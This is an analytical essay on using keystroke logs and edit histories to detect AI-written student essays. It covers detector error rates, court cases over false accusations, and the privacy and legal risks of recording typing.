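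Grammarly warns that its Authorship tool "may not capture 100% of cases accurately" but gives no error rate. Some of the failures it lists would hurt honest students. Authorship keeps its data on one device, so if a student starts an essay on a laptop and continues on a library computer, everything from the laptop is labeled "Unknown". The tracked history may also become unreliable in Word documents longer than 20 pages. Other failures would help dishonest students. Plagiarism Today's *Grammarly Updates Authorship, Improves Labeling* (2025) reports that the first version labeled any text rewritten by Grammarly's own "Humanizer" as "Typed by a Human", with only a subheading to indicate that AI had rephrased it. Grammarly has since fixed the label. An essay that a student retypes from a chatbot on a phone would presumably still count as human-typed.

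GPTZero, which makes one of the text detectors, offers a similar replay. GPTZero's *Writing Replay Anywhere FAQ* (2026) describes a browser extension that stores an ordered list of insertions, deletions and pastes. By default only the student can see the replay, but the student can share it through a link. GPTZero claims in the FAQ that the replay "proves you wrote your draft yourself", but no such record can prove that. GPTZero's report lists the largest pastes and the bursts of writing, and according to the company it also indicates whether the typing looks natural.

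GPTZero does publish error figures for one part of this judgment, the detection of autotypers, which are programs that type a finished text with fake pauses and corrections. *Which Autotyper Detection Software Is Best?*, a post by Thomas on the company's own blog, reports that its detector reached 98.5% accuracy, 99.9% precision and 97% recall on a benchmark covering seven autotypers. A rival, Originality.ai, caught 70%. GPTZero's three figures are consistent if about 48% of the samples were autotyped, which would mean the detector wrongly flagged about 0.1% of the human ones.

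If that rate held in a school where 10 of 1,000 essays were autotyped, the detector would flag about 10 essays correctly and 1 wrongly. That would be an excellent result, but GPTZero built the benchmark, and Thomas does not describe the people whose typing the benchmark used or say whether the detector was trained on the same seven programs. The figures also don't apply to students who copy text by hand instead of using an autotyper.

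Google Docs keeps a version history without extra software and adds no warnings or scores. Google's *Find what's changed in a file* notes that the service sometimes merges revisions, that only people who can edit a file can see its history, and that the owner can permanently delete the history. A teacher with a view-only link therefore cannot inspect the history. Versions may be missing because the student hid something, because Google merged them, or because the student deleted old drafts without expecting to need them.

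### Trials outside the laboratory

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher et al., 2026) analyzed 928 participants in three Prolific studies that used a keystroke screening tool between May and July 2025. The tool flagged anyone who pasted text or pressed far fewer keys than an answer of that length would need. The researchers then compared each flagged person's key presses with the final answer to judge whether the person could have typed it. About 9% of participants, or roughly 84 people, had submitted answers consistent with help from AI or another outside source, despite measures to deter this.

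Other data suggest that most of these flags were right. The flagged participants outperformed the rest by up to 1.5 standard deviations, were more than twice as likely to share a location with another participant, and answered questionnaires less consistently. Honest people who dictated their answers would have no obvious reason to differ in all these ways. A person can also check a flag without a classifier, because a 400-character answer that came with a dozen key presses can't have been typed in that box.

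However, Davalos and Zhang cite the tool as a deployed system reported to miss hybrid AI use, in which people combine AI text with their own. The rule misses this work because someone who retypes or paraphrases a chatbot's answer presses about as many keys as someone who composes one. The 9% therefore probably underestimates the share of assisted answers, and the miss rate is unknown.

Asher and colleagues studied paid adults who risked losing a small payment, so their results may not carry over to students. Classroom trials have so far produced less evidence about errors. At the University of California, Los Angeles, instructors could opt in to Clarity in the winter and spring terms of 2026, according to UCLA's *Turnitin Clarity Enhancement*. The trial has closed, and UCLA says it will post the findings when available. Because instructors volunteered, the findings may reflect people who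 already liked the idea.

Dr. Harfe, an instructor at the University of Florida, collected 310 essays with Grammarly Authorship reports from students across seven colleges. According to Grammarly, the replay let Harfe watch essays develop from an AI draft to a finished product, and the study tracked AI use word by word. But the data were the software's own labels, and without an independent record of what the students did, a study like this cannot measure how often those labels were wrong.

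In *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, Gortmaker (2026) describes using Process Feedback, a free browser extension that analyzes drafting and revision in Google Docs, for two years in small seminars and a 70-student lecture course. He says it lets him assign take-home essays with confidence that he is evaluating students' own thinking, and he uses the records in grading, in conversations with students and in a classroom activity. His experience is good evidence that the method is practical for a teacher who knows the students, but weaker evidence that it is accurate, since a teacher seldom learns when a student has retyped an AI essay without being detected.

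### How many flags would be right

Mehta and colleagues tested a LightGBM detector on typing from unfamiliar writers and reported error rates of 3.4% and 2.3%. Suppose a school uses this detector on 1,000 essays, 100 of them copied from a chatbot. If 2.3% is the false-positive rate, as the paper's section on metrics implies, the detector would flag about 97 copied essays and 21 genuine ones. The table gives the share of flags that would be correct under that definition and with the two rates swapped. The unseen topic is gun control.

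| Situation | Copied essays flagged | Genuine essays flagged | Flags that are right | Under the swapped definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen writers, 100 copied | 97 | 21 | 82% | 76% |
| Unseen topic, 100 copied | 78 | 139 | 36% | 30% |
| Unseen writers, 10 copied | 10 | 23 | 30% | 22% |

The detector and its error rates are the same in the top and bottom rows, so the share of correct flags falls from 82% to 30% only because fewer students copied. If a school succeeded in discouraging copying, its flags would therefore become less reliable, and the school couldn't easily notice because it doesn't know how many students copied.

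The middle row shows the effect of a new essay question. A teacher who acted on every flag would catch 78 copyists and accuse 139 honest students. This row is only a rough guide, because the people in that test retyped their own earlier writing, not a chatbot's.

These error rates also apply to single windows of typing, but a school has to judge whole essays. If the school flagged every essay with a suspicious window, it would wrongly flag about 153 of the 900 genuine essays, based on the earlier estimate of 17% for independent errors. Even if the detector caught every copied essay, only 40% of its flags would be right. Requiring most windows to look copied would remove many false flags, but the detector might then miss students who copied only part of an essay.

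Mehta and colleagues warn that false positives could lead to unjustified accusations. The commercial tools might do better or worse than LightGBM. Without published error rates for Clarity's flags, a school that bought Clarity cannot do this calculation for it.

### Innocent causes of a suspicious record

Some false flags occur by chance, but others occur because software records ordinary ways of working badly. The table extends Davalos and Zhang's list of innocent behaviors that look like AI use and suggests how a student could explain them.

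| Innocent cause | What the record contains | What might support the student |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting in another editor | One large paste and a short writing time | The original file and its saved versions |
| Working offline | A block of text that arrives at the start of a session | The local file |
| Dictation | Whole phrases with few or no key presses | A demonstration with the same software |
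| Word prediction or other assistive technology | Several characters for each key press | A demonstration, or an accommodation already on file |
| An instructor's template | A large early insertion | The template |
| Typing up a handwritten draft | Steady typing with few revisions | The paper draft |
| Changing computers | Earlier text with no known source | The document's own version history |
| Typing in a second language | Slow typing and unusual pauses | Supervised writing by the same student |

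Some of these causes affect the same students every time. Someone who dictates because of an injury will produce a strange record for every essay, so a school that treats repeated flags as stronger evidence will be most confident in accusing a student who has done nothing wrong.

It is harder to predict how a detector will classify second-language writers. Frequent pauses inside words could make a writer seem to be copying, while long pauses elsewhere could make the same person seem to be composing. Davalos and Zhang point out that pauses and bursts differ between first- and second-language writers, and want schools to measure false positives for each group before using any such system.

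Schools can prevent some of these problems by requiring students to do all their writing in the recorded editor. Mehta and colleagues assume such a platform, with no pasting or autocomplete. Griffith University's *What is Turnitin Clarity?* asks students to draft, edit and revise in Clarity wherever possible so that the report reflects their work accurately, and warns that the course convenor may review anything they paste. But Clarity needs an internet connection while students write, and a platform that accepts only typed input would exclude people who cannot type. They would need an exemption, which would make the record of little use for judging their essays.

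### Students accused and students cleared

Hingham High School in Massachusetts used an edit history against a student whose case reached a federal court. An Advanced Placement history teacher had flagged the student's draft script for a documentary as possibly AI-generated. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, the teacher said the document's revision history showed less than an hour of work, compared with seven to nine hours for other students on similar assignments. The script also credited books to authors with names such as "Jane Doe".

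The school gave the student and a classmate failing grades for the plagiarized parts but let them start over on the final phase. The student also received a Saturday detention and was barred from joining the National Honor Society. His parents sued in September 2024. Route Fifty's *Judge rebuffs family's bid to change grade in AI cheating case* (2024) reports that a magistrate judge denied the family immediate relief, finding no sign that the teachers had been "hasty". The ruling was preliminary, and the family's lawyer said the case would continue.

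The revision history helped the school, but it recorded only an hour of work, and the student could have drafted the script elsewhere. That would not explain the odd book credits, which are the kind of error chatbots were known for. The case therefore supports using a process record to back up other evidence, but it is weak evidence of how a court would treat a short writing time alone.

In 2021, before chatbots were common, Dartmouth's medical school accused students of cheating in remote exams because logs from Canvas, its course platform, seemed to show them opening course material during the exams. But FIRE, a civil-liberties group, explains that a device can contact the platform automatically while asleep or out of use, so a log may contain visits the student never made. Dartmouth did not give the students the full logs, which might have shown whether the visits were automatic. It eventually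 dropped the charges. EFF, a digital-rights group, argues that nobody should use such logs as evidence of cheating.

Clarity's playback is much more detailed than a list of page visits, so Dartmouth's technical error would not recur in the same form. But students still see the Clarity report only if the instructor allows it, so the procedural error could easily recur. A student who can't inspect the record can't point out that a large paste was a template or that a session is missing.

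Tech & Learning's *He Was Falsely Accused of Using AI* describes how William Quarterman used an edit history to defend himself after a text detector flagged his essay and his professor accused him of cheating. He had written the essay in Google Docs, and the time-stamped history showed him writing it over two or three hours. His family also showed that the detector flagged parts of the Book of Genesis and Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech. The university cleared him, and he graduated on time. Because the family presented both kinds of evidence, it is hard to know how much the edit history helped. Edit histories do not always persuade an instructor or a committee.

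Another student won his case with no reported use of a process record. Adelphi University, in New York State, accused Orion Newby of improperly using AI, relying partly on a text detector, and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop. A second offense could have led to suspension or expulsion. According to Steptoe, another law firm, a court ruled on January 28, 2026 that the finding was without merit because the university had failed to consider his evidence. Newsday reports that the judge ordered Adelphi to expunge his record. Steptoe contrasts the ruling with Yang v. Neprash, in which a federal court in Minnesota sided with the university after a doctoral student sued several of its officials.

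These cases became public because someone complained or sued, so they cannot show how often process records lead to a wrong result. As with contest appeals, any count of errors misses students who accept a penalty they did not deserve.

### A defense or a burden

Supporters of process records argue mainly that the records protect honest students. An accused student can use an edit history to explain how they wrote an essay, whereas a text detector gives them only a score to dispute. Goldbach, who founded the process-recording company Mentafy, cites a 2023 test in which seven text detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English speakers. The best current detectors make far fewer mistakes, but some professors still use weaker ones. Grammarly quotes a student who finds it "endlessly valuable" to be able to prove authorship when instructors run AI checks on everything. Grammarly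 chose this testimonial, but there is no reason to doubt that some students feel this way.

A clean typing record is weaker evidence of honest work when a copyist could easily have produced one. Suppose a panel thinks a student is equally likely to have copied or composed an essay, and the LightGBM detector then finds nothing suspicious in the typing. With Mehta and colleagues' error rates for unseen writers, the chance that the student copied falls from 50% to about 3%. With their rates for an unseen topic, it falls only to about 21%. It stays at 50% if the student could have used software whose forged logs pass as often as genuine ones. That possibility is realistic, because LightGBM classified 97% of forged logs as genuine before retraining.

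Goldbach is right that the drafting history is "the one thing a paraphrasing tool cannot fake", but autotypers are sold to fake it. His point is stronger for a six-week history in which an argument fails and the student rebuilds it. To fake that, software would have to invent a series of plausible but worse drafts, and the student would have to be able to discuss them. A typical short assignment written in one evening offers much less protection.

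The opposing argument is that process records make students responsible for proving their innocence. The Star's *A new headache for honest students* (2025) describes a student who received a zero on a mock cover letter worth 15% of her grade, with a brief note from the professor saying he believed a chatbot had written it. A student in that position needs a record made before she was accused. Grammarly treats this as normal in its marketing, inviting students to "build a case for your work as you write". Evisions, an education-technology company, objects on its blog that a keystroke log can be used only to answer "did the student type this?" If so, students are being asked for evidence that does not settle whether a chatbot wrote the work.

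This objection is strongest where a school treats a missing record as suspicious. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 students copied, and that 60% of them and 20% of the honest students have no usable record. Then 240 students have no record, and 180 of them, or three-quarters, are honest.

A voluntary system can also put growing pressure on students to take part. If more honest students record their work, until only 5% of them lack a record, the group without one consists of 60 copyists and 45 honest students. Those 45 look far more suspicious than before, although they have not changed how they work. Some of them may lack a record because they use a shared computer, write by hand or dictate.

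The two positions are partly compatible because they concern different uses of the same record. Schools can accept a log that a student offers as evidence without drawing any conclusion about students who have none. The Adelphi ruling gives this approach some support, since the court faulted the university for failing to consider the student's evidence. When schools expect a log from everyone, the critics are right, and the benefit to students like Quarterman does not justify presuming that students without one are guilty.

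Davalos and Zhang likewise think a flag cannot support a finding of misconduct. They set four conditions for using process data: telling students in plain language what the software logs, showing them the same timeline the instructor sees, using flags only to start a discussion, and measuring false positives across groups beforehand. Authorship and GPTZero's replay come close to meeting the second condition, because the student sees the record before deciding whether to share it. Clarity meets it only when the instructor turns on the option to show students the timeline. Turnitin also describes its flags as signs that a closer review may be needed, and Grammarly advises against using Authorship to penalize students.

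But a conversation can be unfair if the teacher already suspects the student. A teacher who has just seen five red flags may ask the student to explain them, and a nervous student may do it badly. It would help if the teacher asked how the student wrote the essay before looking at the record. An honest student who says "I wrote it in Word and pasted it in" has then explained all five flags before being shown any of them.

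## What recording costs in privacy

A teacher who opens a writing replay to look for signs of a chatbot also sees when the student worked and which sentences the student abandoned. Suppose a student writing an essay about charges for drivers types three sentences about a parent who works nights, then deletes them. They don't appear in the finished essay, but they remain in a full keystroke log. Keystroke timing can also reveal information the student never typed.

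### Recognizing people by their typing

TypeNet, one of the detectors in the typing experiments, began as a tool for recognizing people. In one test, it had ten labeled samples from each of 1,000 people and had to match five unlabeled samples to the right person. Each sample was 50 keystrokes long. TypeNet ranked the right person first in 67% of cases and among the top 50 in 99.8%. This took only 750 keystrokes per person, or about 125 words, an eighth of the length of the 1,000-word essay. Limiting the candidates to people from the typist's own country raised the share ranked first to 84%.

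These figures would probably be lower in everyday use, because the samples were sentences from an online typing test that most people would finish in one sitting on one keyboard. TypeNet's error rate was 17% on logs of ordinary computer use by about 90 people over two and a half years, compared with 1.2% at best on the typing test. Both rates are for a threshold at which it rejected the right person as often as it accepted a wrong one.

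Typing also changes over time. *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) tested people on the same passwords for eight weeks, and the error rate rose by 58 to 75%, which would turn a rate of 10% into 16 to 17.5%. This gives people some protection from old recordings, but a school comparing students with a personal baseline would have to keep collecting new samples.

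The closest evidence on students comes from *Identification Based on Typing Patterns Between Programming and Free Text*, by Peltola, Kangas and colleagues. They studied 113 people who took an online programming course at the University of Helsinki in 2017 and then sat a supervised exam. From 12 weeks of coursework, they calculated each student's average time between the two keys in each of 25 common pairs, then looked for the closest match in later typing.

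| Later typing | Right student ranked first | Right student in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Last two weeks of coursework | 96% | 100% |
| Programming in the exam | 73% | 92% |
| Essays in the exam | 50% | 83% |

The method identified half of the students from short essays, even though the exam changed the room, the keyboard and the task. Guessing would put the right student first less than 1% of the time. So removing names from keystroke logs before sharing them with researchers does not make the logs anonymous.

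The same matching could link accounts on different websites. A company with typing data from a writing platform and from an anonymous discussion forum could look for the same person in both. Typing alone would rarely be enough to identify someone among many accounts. If a method wrongly accepts 1.2% of strangers, comparing one log with a million accounts would produce about 12,000 false matches. But a company usually also knows each account's country, language and hours of use, which together could reduce the list to a few people.

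Any website that transmits text while the user types could collect timing data that identifies the user, without special software. In *You Are as You Type*, Dehling, Koch and colleagues replayed the typing of 28 people in a browser in Germany and sent each character to a server as it appeared. The server recorded only when each character arrived. With the server in the United States, their method assigned 2.14% of the texts to the wrong person, slightly fewer than with the original typing times.

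### Guessing at language, mood and health

Typing can also give clues about people whose names are unknown. CREST, a British security research center, describes an experiment with 492 native speakers of five languages. A classifier distinguished native English speakers from the others with a balanced accuracy of 71%, where guessing gives 50%. Another experiment tested how well the letter pairs in a person's own name could be detected, since people seem to type them differently after so much practice. The balanced accuracy was about 70%.

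Condrey warns that stress, fatigue and anxiety slow typing and change how people edit. He cites a study that compared truthful with deceptive reviews and essays, which is weak support for a claim about mood. Epp, Lippold and Mandryk (2011) tested the link more directly by asking people how they felt during ordinary computer use. Their classifiers identified states such as nervousness and tiredness with 77 to 88% accuracy, but the study was small.

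There is stronger evidence that typing can reveal illness. The neuroQWERTY project measured how long 42 people with early Parkinson's disease and 43 people without it held down each key, and these times separated the groups with an AUC of 0.81. Parkinson's is so rare among people of student age that nearly every student such a test flagged would be healthy. The privacy risk is greater for older employees, because an employer that records typing to check for AI use would also hold data that bear on their health.

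Recording key presses but not releases would remove the measure that neuroQWERTY used. It would not prevent identification, since the data Dehling and colleagues replayed contained only key presses.

### How much each method has to record

The detection methods differ greatly in how much data they need.

| Record | What it was enough to detect | What else it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Submission times | Answers too fast for anyone to have read the question | Working hours |
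| Snapshots 15 to 45 seconds apart | Simulated delegation in code | Much of the deleted work |
| Keystroke log | Transcription in controlled experiments | All deleted text, and clues to identity and health |
| Screenshots every second | Simulated cheating on the same computer | Anything on the screen, including private messages |

Davalos and Zhang argue that software that already autosaves could produce their warning signs without new surveillance. They say all their measures work without storing the content and with records as infrequent as one every 45 seconds. This is true of their programming measures, which need only the size of each change, but not of all their writing measures, because some use typing intervals, which snapshots lack.

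Telling transcription from composition takes more than snapshots, but it may not take millisecond timing. In the experiment by Crossley and colleagues, people copying text inserted and deleted far less than people composing it, and a log could record those counts without exact times. Measures of how quickly a person moves between particular keys need fine timing. A school has little reason to collect them, because they identify people best and transferred worst between kinds of question in the Korean experiment.

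Screen capture records much more. *A machine learning assistant for detecting fraudulent activities* (Ortin et al., 2025) describes a system for remote programming exams at the University of Oviedo in Spain. The software captures each student's screen once per second, and a neural network examines the screenshots three at a time. If it detects a forbidden activity, the instructor hears a beep, looks at the images and decides what to do. A two-hour exam produces 7,200 screenshots per student, or 1.44 million for 200 students.

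Ortin et al. report 95.18% accuracy, but they staged the cheating in their data, and a chatbot open on a phone would not appear on the recorded screen. A system with high accuracy can also raise many false alarms, each of which gives an instructor a reason to look through an honest student's screen. Ortin et al. describe an earlier screenshot system, by Smirani and Boulahia, with 98.5% accuracy, 99.8% recall and 1.8% precision. If those figures come from one test, about 1 sample in 3,600 showed cheating, and the system raised about 55 false alarms for each correct one.

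### Making the record less revealing

Condrey proposes rounding every inter-keystroke interval down to a multiple of 5 milliseconds, so that 143 becomes 140. He reasons that this changes a one-second planning pause by less than 0.5% but a 100-millisecond interval by up to 5%, so it should obscure who is typing more than it obscures their thinking. He did not test this. His chart of the trade-off between privacy and accuracy is a projection from other studies, and he says it needs testing on real data.

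The available measurements suggest that rounding to 5 milliseconds is far too fine to hide who is typing. Rounding down shortens everyone's intervals by 2.5 milliseconds on average, which doesn't help hide anyone because the shift is the same for all typists. It also adds a random error of about 1.4 milliseconds, but averaging 25 instances of a student typing "th" reduces that error to about 0.3 milliseconds, much less than the differences between typists.

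Dehling and colleagues used data with a resolution of 10 milliseconds, already coarser than Condrey's proposal, and their method still assigned only 2.96% of texts to the wrong person. When they limited the browser's clock further, to 16.7 milliseconds, the error was 3.21%. It began to grow noticeably only between 20 and 40 milliseconds, and even at 200 milliseconds it was only 24%. But the method had only 28 people to choose from, which is easier than identifying someone in a large university.

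Rounding timestamps protects so little partly because the errors average out. With a clock that ticks every 200 milliseconds, a 130-millisecond interval appears as 200 about 65% of the time and as 0 otherwise, so the average is still 130. Rounding each interval down to a multiple of 200 milliseconds instead, and discarding the original times, would turn every interval below 200 into 0 but leave a 2.4-second pause unchanged. This might remove most of the identifying rhythm while keeping the pauses that matter for composition, but it would need testing, because people may also differ in where and how long they pause.

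Adding noise to keystroke timings is another way to protect typists' privacy. *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation* (2016) reports that random delays of 25 milliseconds, too short for the typist to notice, reduced identification accuracy by 20%.

Differential privacy adds enough random noise to limit what anyone can learn about one person from the output. Epsilon (ε) sets the limit, so that changing one person's data can multiply the probability of any output by at most e^ε. Condrey cites a keystroke study in which accuracy fell by about 15% for every 0.10 reduction in ε, and he calls this loss moderate. At that rate, reducing ε by 0.50 would lower accuracy by about 75%, so "moderate" fits only small reductions.

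There is also a more basic conflict. If the software applied differential privacy to a student's whole log before anyone analyzed it, the chance of a flag could be at most e^ε times as high for a copied essay as for a genuine one. For every test,

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate.

Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a test with a 1% false-positive rate could catch at most 2.7% of copyists. Catching the 31% that Condrey's effect size implies would require an ε of at least 3.4, which is a weak privacy guarantee. Differential privacy works much better for statistics about a whole class than for verdicts on individuals, because a verdict has to depend on that person's data.

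Processing the log on the student's own device avoids some of these problems, because the software could send the university only a score. But the university would have to trust a score from a computer that the student controls. Condrey would also leave out of the collected data which keys were pressed. This gives limited protection, because his measure has to match each pause to a word, and the university has the finished essay.

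Setting a date for deleting logs limits the damage from a leak or later reuse. Condrey recommends deleting the raw timing data once the university has reached a decision, and keeping only the score and a cryptographic commitment, which can be used later to check whether a log matches the original. However, a student who appeals needs the raw log. If Dartmouth's medical school had deleted its Canvas logs after charging its students, nobody could have checked whether the visits were automatic. Deleting the log only after the time for appeals has passed would be safer.

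### The law in December 2026

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines biometric data as the result of technical processing of physical, physiological or behavioral characteristics "which allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. Typing rhythm can meet this definition. The GDPR forbids processing biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A university would probably need an exception to check whether the right student is typing, but probably not if it only counts pastes. Comparing a student with a personal baseline is a less clear case. The log is personal data in all three cases, so the university needs a legal basis and may not keep it longer than necessary.

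The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including AI intended for "monitoring and detecting prohibited behaviour of students during tests". The duties include human oversight, record-keeping and documented accuracy. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but a new regulation has postponed most of them to December 2, 2027, according to Mills's *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks they only give Brussels more time.

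Even after that date, much of the recording described here may fall outside the rule. A supervised quiz is clearly a test, but an essay that a student drafts over three weeks may not be, and a replay that makes no automated judgment may not count as AI.

Another part of the Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI that infers people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines give the way a person types as an example of such data. A writing platform that labeled a student "anxious" from typing rhythm would therefore take a serious legal risk in the EU.

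The best-known biometric privacy law in the United States, Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, offers little protection here. It covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the retina, iris, hand and face, but doesn't mention typing. A company whose exam software scans faces must give written notice, obtain a written release and publish a deletion schedule. But the law exempts financial institutions that are subject to a federal privacy statute, and federal judges have dismissed suits against universities on the ground that making student loans puts them in that category.

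Courts and regulators have reached different conclusions about remote exams, depending on the method and the legal basis:

- In 2020, a court in Amsterdam let the city's university keep using Proctorio, which monitors webcam, microphone and screen, despite objections from student councils. An appeal court agreed in 2021.
- In 2021, Italy's data-protection authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over exam-monitoring software, partly because students could not freely refuse.
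- In 2022, a federal judge in Ohio ruled in Ogletree v. Cleveland State University that making a student show his bedroom to a webcam before a test was an unreasonable search.

The Ohio ruling rests on the Fourth Amendment, which restricts public universities but not private ones. None of the three decisions concerned keystroke logs alone. Logs are easier to defend than a view of a bedroom, but the Italian decision's reasoning about consent could also apply to them.

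### How people respond to being recorded

Most research on how people react to being monitored concerns webcams and workplaces, not writing. Woldeab and Brothen (2019), in *21st Century Assessment*, studied 631 students and found that those prone to test anxiety scored lower, especially if they took the exam with online monitoring. Ravid and colleagues (2022) reviewed electronic monitoring at work, combining 94 samples with more than 23,000 workers. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, and monitored workers were slightly more stressed (a correlation of about 0.11).

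The effect of recording on how people write is less clear. A student who expects the teacher to watch a replay may avoid trying out a weak argument, or may draft in another program and paste in the result. Either response would make the record less useful. An experiment could randomly assign students to recorded and unrecorded editors and compare their essays.

People with disabilities face a harder choice, because a student who needs an exemption has to disclose a condition that a finished essay would never have revealed. Condrey notes that screen readers and braille displays change the timing of key presses, and that the timing of eye-controlled typing depends partly on the device. He recommends offering another way to show authorship in addition to a personal baseline. He also cites a study of large writing tests in which keystroke detectors differed little in fairness between demographic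 groups, with small differences by gender. Even if that result holds elsewhere, it may not extend to disability.

Condrey says that recording should be opt-in, and that students who refuse should lose no marks and be offered an oral defense instead. In the Helsinki course, however, installing the recording plugin counted as permission to collect and use the data. Students could follow the course without the plugin but could not earn credit.

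### Records that the student keeps

The strongest privacy argument for recording is that the alternatives can be worse. A university that distrusts take-home essays may turn to webcams, room scans or screenshots, all of which are much more intrusive than a saved draft history. For an accused student, the evidence may be worth some loss of privacy.

How much privacy a student loses depends largely on who holds the log. If the student keeps it and the university holds only a seal made at submission, the university learns nothing about the student's rhythm, working hours or deleted sentences unless the student shares them. In an appeal, the student could release the log, and the panel could use the seal to confirm that nobody had altered it since submission. Condrey proposes most of this arrangement, with students able to export their own records and universities keeping a commitment.

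A seal on a log cannot show that the typing was genuine, so a log from an autotyper would pass the check. Students would also need to be able to release only part of a log. Otherwise, a student who had written and deleted sentences about a parent would have to reveal them to show that a paragraph was their own.
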